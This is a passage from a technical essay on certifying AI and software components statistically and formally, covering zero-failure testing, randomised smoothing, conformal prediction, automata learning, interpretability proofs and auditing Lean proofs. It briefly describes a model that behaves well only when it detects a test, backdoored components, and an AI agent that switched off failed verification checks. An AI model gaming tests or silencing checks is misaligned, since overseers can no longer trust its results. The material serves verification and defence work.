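| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

If people use the component ten million times a day, a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 uses still permits 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed for the same limit from 29,956 to about 47,400. If the engineer repairs the component after that failure, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested the old version.

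The choice of formula can matter more than the amount of testing. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems for regulators with a limit on the failure rate based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. After 1,000 clean trials, this limit is 3.9%, 13 times as high as the exact one. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million clean trials instead of 29,956. The paper warns that the bound is so conservative that developers might have to abandon adequate models. It also says regulators have to accept a remaining chance that the true failure rate is above the certified limit.

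### One failure in a billion hours

Requirements for critical aircraft systems are far stricter than 1 in 10,000. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. It argues that this limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

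If a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failure is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when T is about 3/r, which is 3 × 10⁹ hours for a rate of one failure per 10⁹ hours. To test for that rate, one copy of the system would have to run without failure for about 342,000 years, or 10,000 copies for about 34 years each.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion for a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Testing faster than real time, one of several workarounds they consider, helps only if the component receives inputs rarely. If it gets one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs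 a second, so faster testing would save little time.

Another way is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program, Butler and Finelli calculate that developers would have to remove 23 faults before the predicted failure rate was low enough, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini show that progress slows because frequent faults tend to appear first. The remaining ones are rare, so removing each of them improves the program only slightly. In one set of test data, the total testing time after 40 repairs was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 repairs it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and most models used for this extrapolation do not account for that.

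Developers also cannot rely on writing several versions of the program and taking a majority vote. The calculation behind this approach assumes that the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can confirm this at such low failure rates.

Testing can support more modest claims. To support a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 hours, an engineer needs to run about 34 copies for a year without failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. The paper also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating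 software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Stopping early and choosing among candidates

*Statistical model checking* samples whole runs of a system. For example, a simulator runs a car's cruise control many times with random disturbances, and a program checks each run against a temporal property. The result puts a bound on the probability of a violation in the simulator, which serves as the environment model. Because the method needs only simulated runs, it works for control loops that are too complicated for reachability analysis.

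Simulations can be slow, so engineers would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. They can't simply recalculate the 95% limit after every run and stop when they like the result, because each extra look is another chance to be wrong. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised a *sequential test* that allows for this. Suppose the engineer wants to accept a system that fails in 1 run in 1,000, reject one that fails in 1 run in 100, and be wrong at most about 5% of the time in either case. The test keeps a score:

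- a run without a violation adds ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905;
- a run with a violation subtracts ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303;
- the engineer accepts the system at ln 19, or 2.944, and rejects it at −2.944.

With the sequential test, the engineer can accept the system after 326 runs without a violation. One violation before then raises the number to 581, and the engineer rejects the system if two violations occur in the first 185 runs. For a system that fails in 1 run in 1,000, the sequential test needs about 400 runs on average, while a conventional test with the same error limits needs 628. If the failure rate is between the two chosen values, the engineer may end up either accepting or rejecting the system.

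A similar error can arise when a generator produces many candidates. Suppose a language model writes 14 versions of a component, each of which fails on 1 input in 10,000, and an engineer runs 29,956 independent trials on each. Any one version has a 5% chance of passing them all. The chance that at least one of the 14 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, and the engineer would then claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for a version that fails at exactly that rate. Versions with higher failure rates could pass in the same way. One remedy is to divide the permitted error of 5% by the number of candidates, which raises the requirement to about 56,300 trials each. Another is to choose a version first and then test it on new inputs.

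### Randomised smoothing

For a large image classifier, sampling can also replace much of the deterministic network verification described earlier. *Randomised smoothing* builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the image many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each colour value. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within this distance:

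```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99, it is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a straight boundary separates the winning label from another label. If the boundary is 1.16 from the image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the image on the winning side 99% of the time. If an attacker moves the image 1.16 towards the boundary, the noise carries it across half the time, and the winning label is about to change. Cohen and colleagues showed that no other arrangement of the labels with the same p allows a smaller move to change the winning label.

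R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an R of 1.16 allows all 3,072 values in a small colour image to change at once by about 5 levels out of 255. It doesn't cover every change to a single pixel, because turning a black pixel white changes three values by 1, a distance of 1.73. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green.

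The probability p comes from a zero-failure test. If 299 noisy copies all get the same label, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The engineer should first pick the label using a separate, smaller sample. R grows slowly with more samples, reaching only about 2.0 even when 100,000 copies all agree. If the engineer certifies 10,000 images at 95% confidence, up to 500 certificates could be wrong on average, so researchers often use 99.9% instead.

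Nobody has to examine the weights, so the size of the network affects only the running time. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the engineer has to install that version, which runs the network many times for each decision. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise.

### Conformal prediction

An engineer can let a model return several answers and guarantee how often the right one is among them. *Conformal prediction* does this with labelled examples that were not used in training. Each example gets a score that is high when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the engineer takes the 90th lowest score as a threshold. For a new input, the method returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

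The proof assumes that the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the method includes the correct answer in its list. This works for any model, but a poor model produces long lists, which may be too long to use.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs and does not apply to each input individually. Suppose 90% of a car's camera images come from daytime and 10% from night. A method that covers the correct answer in 95% of the day images and 45% of the night images meets the 90% target exactly, despite its low coverage at night. An engineer who needs 90% coverage at night has to calibrate separately on night images. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the true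 coverage for one particular set is typically within about 3 percentage points of the target.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose an engineer tests a language model with 1,000 prompts, consisting of ten wordings each of 100 questions. If the model treats all ten wordings of a question alike, the engineer has run only 100 independent trials. If no prompt produces a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. Adding more wordings of the same questions would not lower this limit.

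The inputs in use may also differ from those in the test, a problem statisticians call *distribution shift*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model's overall failure rate as a weighted sum of its failure rates in different subject areas, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a model fails on 5% of medical questions and 0.1% of all others. If 1% of questions are medical, its overall failure rate is 0.15%. If a hospital adopts the model and the medical share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 1.1%, seven times as high, although the model has not changed.

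A confidence threshold chosen on one set of questions may not control errors on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) lets a model answer only when its stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question on. Thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, were meant to keep errors among the accepted answers to 20%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rate was 21.3% for Qwen2.5-14B but 49.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, which still answered 96% of the questions. Without labelled examples from the new setting, an engineer cannot tell in advance how close the error rate will be to the target. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993, writing that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability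 in another.

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Someone who finds one input that makes the component fail can send it every time, so the failure rate for that user is 100%. If an attacker can only guess, the tester's formula gives their chance of success. Against a component that fails on exactly 1 input in 10,000, 29,956 random attempts have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. Randomised smoothing withstands a deliberate attacker only if the change they make to the input is within its radius.

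The last assumption is that the component behaves the same way in the test as in use. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption with software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. A synthesised component might do something similar without anyone planning it, if its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests. The component would then pass every trial, but the calculated limit would not apply to normal use.

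More trials of the same kind don't help, because a component can react to a single rare feature of its input. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that a sound verifier that can only query a model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. If a component misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, testing every number at a billion queries per second would take 585 years. An engineer can make the test harder for the component to detect by sampling inputs from real use and checking the outputs afterwards. Otherwise the evidence has to come from the code or the weights.

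### Bounds for language models

To apply a statistical limit to a language model, an engineer first has to define a distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing this. The engineer describes possible scenarios as a graph, for example with questions as nodes and links between related questions. A Lumos program then draws random paths through the graph and turns each into a conversation. The usual statistical formulas apply because the paths are drawn independently. Anyone can read the program to see which distribution the result refers to.

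Chaudhary and colleagues report that the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gives incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90% in driving scenarios with a right turn in the rain. They also report with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. These lower limits on failure rates can show that a model is unfit for a task, but not that it is fit. High failure rates are also much easier to establish than low ones, since a few dozen trials are enough to show that a model usually fails.

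Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, consider a single prompt, to which a model's responses can vary because it chooses each token at random. In one experiment they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful response. At one setting, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful response was 4.9%. They calculated this limit with a two-sided formula, which uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 and gives slightly higher limits than a one-sided formula.

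They then used the same budget to search for harmful responses. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses the search found gives a lower limit on the total. This limit is proved rather than estimated, because any responses the search missed could only raise the total. At the same setting, the limit was about 6 in 10 million. If people sent that prompt ten million times a day, the model would give an average of at least six harmful responses a day, although the sample contained none. The true rate could still be anywhere between the lower and upper limits, which differ by a factor of about 80,000. Other researchers try to narrow such gaps by using a network's internals to estimate how often rare failures occur.

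Testing at scale also requires someone to decide whether each response is a failure. People are slow, so developers often use a second language model as a judge, and its mistakes affect the result. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of responses that people have labelled. If the judge flags a fraction t of the real failures and a fraction f of the acceptable responses, then a true failure rate of a leads to this rate of flagged responses:

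```
flagged = f + (t − f) · a
```

If the failure rate must be below 5%, and the judge never flags a good response but misses half the failures, the flagged rate must be below 2.5%. An engineer who treated the flagged rate as the failure rate would approve a model with 3% of its responses flagged, although its true failure rate is 6%. Feng and colleagues also make the threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which they can only estimate from the human labels. With a sufficiently accurate judge, their test is better at recognising good models than one that uses the human labels alone.

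The advantage disappears when failures are rare. Suppose the maximum allowed failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good responses. The judge would flag 1.0089% of responses from a model that fails at exactly the allowed rate, and 1% from a perfect model. To tell the two apart, the engineer has to know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely. By the formula that Feng and colleagues use, this would take more than 3 million human labels just to give a perfect model an even chance of passing. Having people check the model's responses directly would take far fewer labels, 29,956.

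## Using a simpler model or an explanation of the component

Someone who had designed a component would know which situations it distinguishes and how it gets from an input to an answer, so they could do more than count its failures. An engineer who did not design it can try to recover that knowledge. They can learn a small model of the component's behaviour and prove the property about the model. They can also work out how a network computes its answers and use the explanation to argue about its accuracy or failure rate.

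### Learning an automaton with L*

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads its input. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the unknown one. If not, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence that only one of them accepts.

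For example, a login component might have two inputs, r for a right password and w for a wrong one, and lock permanently after two wrong passwords in a row. The engineer doesn't know this rule but can use a membership query to check whether the component is locked after a given sequence of inputs.

1. L\* asks about the empty sequence, r and w. None of them locks the component, so L\* proposes an automaton with one state that never locks.
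2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample ww.
3. L\* adds w and ww to its records. The empty sequence and w have looked alike so far, since neither locks the component. But one more w locks it after w and not after the empty sequence, so L\* starts recording what happens after one more w.

The records form a table with sequences as rows and possible continuations as columns, as *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) describes:

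| Sequence so far | Locked now? | Locked after one more w? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | A |
| w | no | yes | B |
| ww | yes | yes | C |
| r | no | no | A |
| wr | no | no | A |
| wwr | yes | yes | C |
| www | yes | yes | C |

The rows have three different patterns, so L\* builds a candidate automaton with three states. The table also gives the transitions. For example, wr has the same pattern as the empty sequence, so a right password in state B leads back to A. This automaton is correct, and L\* found it with 11 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

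Two sequences belong to the same state if every continuation gives the same result after both. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the groups of sequences formed this way are exactly the states of the smallest correct automaton. Properties of a model this small are easy to prove. For example, to prove that a locked component stays locked, the engineer only has to check the two transitions out of state C.

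### When sampling answers the equivalence query

Engineers cannot answer an equivalence query exactly by running a component whose internals they cannot inspect. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to run membership queries as tests and approximate each equivalence query with a larger set of tests. For instance, *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) uses a random walk to generate input sequences and find one on which the model and the system differ.

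Suppose the login component has a back door, so that one particular sequence of 20 inputs leaves it unlocked. The engineer compares the three-state model with the component on 29,956 random sequences of 20 inputs. There are about a million such sequences, so the comparison has a 97% chance of missing the back door. If it does, L\* stops with a model that has no back door. The proof that a locked model stays locked is valid for that model, but the result is false for the component because the back door can unlock it.

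The engineer can still claim, with 95% confidence, that the component disagrees with the model on fewer than 1 in 10,000 sequences drawn in the same way, and so violates the proved property on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. L\* may test several automata before one passes, so the engineer has to divide the permitted 5% error between the tests, as with several candidate programs. Angluin allows half of it for the first test, a quarter for the second, and so on. The first test then needs about 36,900 sequences and the second about 43,800.

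For a single property, testing the component directly gives the same limit with fewer runs. Learning a model is worth the extra work when the engineer has many properties to check, because one comparison of the model with the component supports all of them. A model checker may also find a violation in the model, which the engineer can replay on the component.

If the engineer knows from another source that the component has at most a certain number of states, a finite set of tests is enough to prove whether the model is equivalent to the component. However, each extra state the engineer allows for multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. With two inputs, allowing for 20 extra states requires about a million times as many tests.

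### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

A language model gives each text a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. A *weighted automaton* can do the same, because its transitions carry numbers, which it multiplies along each path before adding up the products. Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to extract such an automaton from a transformer with a single attention layer.

The first step is to rewrite attention as a recurrent network. Attention takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, and a program can compute this as tokens arrive by storing the total weight and the current average. The published formulas divide by the total weight one time too many, which can be fixed by leaving out the last division. The weights also depend on the latest token, so a network that reads the text only once has to keep a separate total and average for every token in the vocabulary.

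They then fill in a table like the one in L\*, with beginnings of texts as rows, continuations as columns, and the network's numerical outputs as entries. The number of states needed is the table's *rank*, the smallest number of rows from which scaling and adding can produce all the others. For example, a model that writes only the letter "a", and stops with probability 1/2 before each letter, gives these probabilities:

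| Beginning | Nothing more | One more "a" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| a | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The second row is half the first, so the rank is 1 and one state is enough. The table for a real network usually has a much higher rank. The engineer can use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to find a close approximation of any lower rank, then build the automaton from that approximation.

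A property proved of the automaton holds for the transformer only to within an error set by the *distance* between them, which is the sum, over all texts, of the differences between the probabilities they assign. Agarwal and colleagues show that this distance is at most the mismatch on texts up to a chosen length plus twice the probability of longer texts. If the distance is at most 0.01 and the automaton never produces a forbidden text, the transformer produces one with probability at most 1%. To prove a limit of one in a million, the engineer would need an automaton 10,000 times closer to the transformer.

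Building such an automaton for a language model is far from feasible, because the table needs a row for every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a maximum length of two tokens already requires 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, and they only sketch their proofs.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test for models that engineers can only query. It checks whether the model's texts follow the same distribution as a known automaton. As stated, the test must accept every model whose distance from the automaton is below a threshold and reject every model whose distance is above it. No finite sample can do that when the distance is very close to the threshold, so a correct version needs a gap between the distances it must accept and those it must reject. They also cite an exact result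 that matches a known class of automata with transformers in which each position attends to a single position, but working language models average over many positions.

### Proofs built on an explanation

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network's weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 transformers. Each transformer had one attention layer and was trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

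The networks give each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1, and then copy the number with the most weight. For the input 12, 10, 7, 3, the 12 gets about 92% of the weight. If the 10 becomes an 11, the 12's share falls to about 77%.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees:

- The *brute-force* proof ignores the explanation and runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs.
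- The *cubic* proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the network is right on simpler inputs such as 12, 10, 10, 3 and 12, 7, 7, 3, it must also be right on 12, 10, 7, 3. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers.
- The *sub-cubic* proofs never consider three numbers together. They bound parts of the network separately and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

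| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |
| One of the weakest sub-cubic proofs | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The amount of computation a proof needs matters more as the task grows. Doubling the range of numbers multiplies the computation by about 32 for the brute-force proof, 8 for the cubic proof and 4 for the sub-cubic proofs.

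The averaging trick shows how an explanation can tighten a bound with almost no extra work. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a setting y. The first part is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. The second averages 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and other inputs can move it by up to 1 either way. The lowest possible total is 9. Minimising each part separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 1 for the second. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part before minimising gives minimums of 10 and −1, which add up to the correct answer of 9.

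These bounds formally guarantee a minimum average accuracy on uniformly random inputs, but they don't rule out an error on any particular input. Under the cubic proof, up to 4.7% of inputs could fail. If an engineer ran the network on 1,000 random inputs and found one failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 0.5%. That limit is tighter and takes much less analysis, but unlike the proof's bound, it isn't certain.

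*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the proof method as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism by how much accuracy can be proved from it and how long the proof is. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, one simplification treated attention as depending only on the size of each number. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for those of the 151 networks where this simplification was closer to the truth.

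An explanation rarely covers everything, and small unexplained remainders can make a proof useless. Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices in the attention calculation with a simple approximation. Each approximation had a small error, but the explanation did not rule out that the errors reinforce one another. The researchers had to assume that they do, so their error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error and their bound on accuracy was trivial.

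The same effect appears in a simple sum: if 100 unexplained parts each raise or lower a score by 1, a proof has to allow for a change of 100. If the directions are unrelated, the typical change is about 10, and the score rises by 50 or more less than once in a million cases. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel out, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates for the typical case.

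Finding the explanation is hard even for tiny networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* offered networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases that are still challenging to explain fully. It argues that networks with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy for researchers to understand before they can fully understand language models with billions.

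### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has been developing the typical-case approach since 2022. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians estimate probabilities. When they don't know how two events are related, they multiply the probabilities as if the events were independent, and revise the estimate when someone finds a connection. The paper calls an estimate of this kind a *heuristic argument*.

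One of its examples is the number of *twin primes*, primes that differ by 2. There are 25 primes among the numbers from 1 to 100, so a random number x in this range is prime with probability 0.25, and so is x + 2. If the events were independent, there would be 100 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 pairs. The true count is 8, and known connections between the events change the estimate as follows:

| What the estimate takes into account | Expected pairs |
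|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.25 |
| If x is odd, so is x + 2 | 12.5 |
| Divisibility by 3 as well | 9.4 |
| Divisibility by 5 as well | 8.8 |
| All other primes as well | 8.25 |

The same reasoning fails badly for x and x + 1. Presuming independence predicts 6 or 7 pairs of consecutive primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Nothing in the first estimate indicates that the reasoning would fail here.

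Christiano and colleagues want a program, a *heuristic estimator*, that does this kind of reasoning for any precisely stated quantity. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a proof, a heuristic estimator always returns its best estimate given the arguments it has received so far. They list six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but at the time of writing they knew of no estimator with all six.

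They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. In the table, the true observation about odd numbers moves the estimate from 6.25 to 12.5, further from 8. An untrusted supplier could therefore mislead a heuristic estimator by presenting only those true arguments that lower the estimated failure rate, whereas a sound proof checker cannot accept a false statement, whoever supplies the proof.

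### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied the presumption to small transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, they chose 256 tokens that the network outputs with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

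Their method, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, splits the network's final internal values into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. Here is a small invented case, in which the network outputs the rare token when the parts add up to at least 10:

| Run | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

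None of the four runs produces the token, so ordinary sampling estimates its probability as 0. Pairing each run's first part with every run's second part gives 16 combinations. Two of them reach 10 (8 with 4, and 8 with 3), so the estimate becomes 12.5%. Pairing the parts of 65,536 runs in the same way gives about 4.3 billion combinations.

The parts in this example are uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other. If the network never produces a second part above 2 when the first part is 8, the true probability could be 0. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the method on the same networks and found that it systematically overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

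Wu and Hilton also tried *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the token more likely and scales each success down to compensate. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. Importance sampling tended to be more accurate than pairing, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. But it still has to find an input that triggers the token, and Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns 0.

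Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. Their method fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values and draws samples from it. At each stage it keeps the samples closest to producing the token, copies them, and varies the copies without letting them fall below that stage's cutoff. If a tenth of the samples survive each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million.

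Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates matter about equally, the staged method did better on the one-layer and four-layer networks, and better or about as well on the two-layer one. Pairing did better when underestimates matter much more, because it tends to overestimate. This tendency suits a safety assessment, but it is only a pattern in these experiments, so an engineer can't treat the estimate as an upper limit. The staged method also assumes independence by default when it fits its distribution. On hexadecimal text, some of its estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the fitted distribution.

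### Estimates without running the network

An estimate can be calculated without sample runs. If the input of a ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, a formula gives the unit's average output as 0.399. Sampling would take about 3,400 draws to get a typical error of 0.01.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole networks of simple layers. Its method, *cumulant propagation*, carries a summary of a probability distribution from layer to layer, whereas bound propagation carries a range. The summary contains averages, variances, correlations and sometimes more complex relationships, up to a chosen level of detail. The method ignores most relationships beyond that level.

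The tests used networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. In networks with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method did particularly well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with that much computation would usually give an estimate of 0.

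These results don't yet cover components that anyone would install. The method has good guarantees only for random weights. Training selects weights that work together, and such connections can make a presumption of independence wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the structure that training created from the remaining randomness, but they expect this to require a record of the training, which an engineer who receives only the finished weights would not have.

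Heuristic estimates are not sound in any of these settings. They are not confidence bounds either, because nothing limits how often the procedure is wrong. One reply is to measure the errors on small networks, as the experiments above did, but this shows little about a large network whose rare outputs nobody can count. ARC's broader reply is a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. A summary of ARC researcher Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes it as the claim that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. Wu and colleagues call the idea bold because it implies that researchers could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

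Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to use such estimates in training as well as in checking, by estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training it until the estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary training might never encounter a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, whereas an estimate could still account for it. But training can lower the estimate by making the estimator wrong instead of making the model safer, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate even when a model is trained to defeat it.

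## Auditing a finished proof

Anyone who receives a proof can check it again, which isn't possible with a heuristic estimate. But a supplier who calls a component "verified" may mean that its results are correct or only that it never overflows, and the proof may concern an older version of the code. An engineer can audit such a claim in six steps. For a proof in Lean, they are:

| Step | What to do | What it can reveal |
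|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the theorem | Look up every definition it uses | A proof of something else |
| 2. List the axioms | Run Lean's "#print axioms" command | Unfinished proofs and added assumptions |
| 3. Compare the statement | Match it against a separately kept copy | A weakened or altered theorem |
| 4. Re-check the proof | Run a checker that other people wrote | A bug in Lean's own checker |
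| 5. Compare the files | Match the verified code with the installed code | A proof about another version |
| 6. Rebuild | Repeat everything on a clean machine | Stale or manipulated results |

A proof's origin determines how strict the audit has to be. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Philipp treats AI agents the same way.

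### Reading the theorem

Suppose a language model has written a function called total, which adds up the absolute values of sensor readings. The supplier delivers this theorem:

```lean
theorem total_correct (a : List Int)
    (len : a.length ≤ 1000)
    (rng : ∀ x ∈ a, -1000 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1000) :
    total a = some (absSum a)
```

The lines that begin with "len" and "rng" are assumptions that limit the list to 1,000 readings, each between −1000 and 1000. The last line is the conclusion, where "some" means the function finished without an overflow. The auditor has to check whether the rest of the system respects the two assumptions, and then read the definitions of total and absSum. If the supplier defined absSum as whatever number total returns, the theorem shows only that total doesn't overflow.

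A familiar name can also have an unfamiliar definition. In Lean's mathematical library, "IsGreatest" means that a number belongs to a set and that no member of the set is larger. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) considers a file that redefines it to mean only that the number belongs to the set. The theorem's text stays the same, but "3 is the greatest element of {3, 7, 9}" becomes easy to prove. Custom notation can hide such a change too, so some checkers can print a statement without the notation.

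Reading takes longest on large projects, such as the Signal proof with its 26,000 trusted lines.

### The axiom list

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists everything that a theorem, or any theorem it uses, takes as true without proof. The entries propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound are normal, because they are the standard axioms of Lean's logic. An entry called sorryAx means that part of the proof is unfinished. The blue tick marks in Lean's editor do not rule this out, because they appear even when a lemma in another file is incomplete. Any other entry is an extra assumption, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

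Some extra entries come from a shortcut in which Lean settles a long calculation by compiling it, running it and recording the answer as an axiom. This is fast, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a failure in which two versions of one string function disagreed. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position in a string, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Together the two answers prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean 4.33.1 therefore displayed its tick marks next to a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

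Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof step, worked correctly in this case. A fourth entry in the axiom list, for the compiled calculation, exposed the false proof. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation, so an auditor can count them. Independent checkers can't confirm these axioms because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

Rocq has a similar command, "Print Assumptions". With tools that rely on solvers, the auditor also has to search the source for statements and settings that switch checking off, as an agent did to silence failed checks in Philipp's SPARK project.

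### Keeping the statement out of the agent's reach

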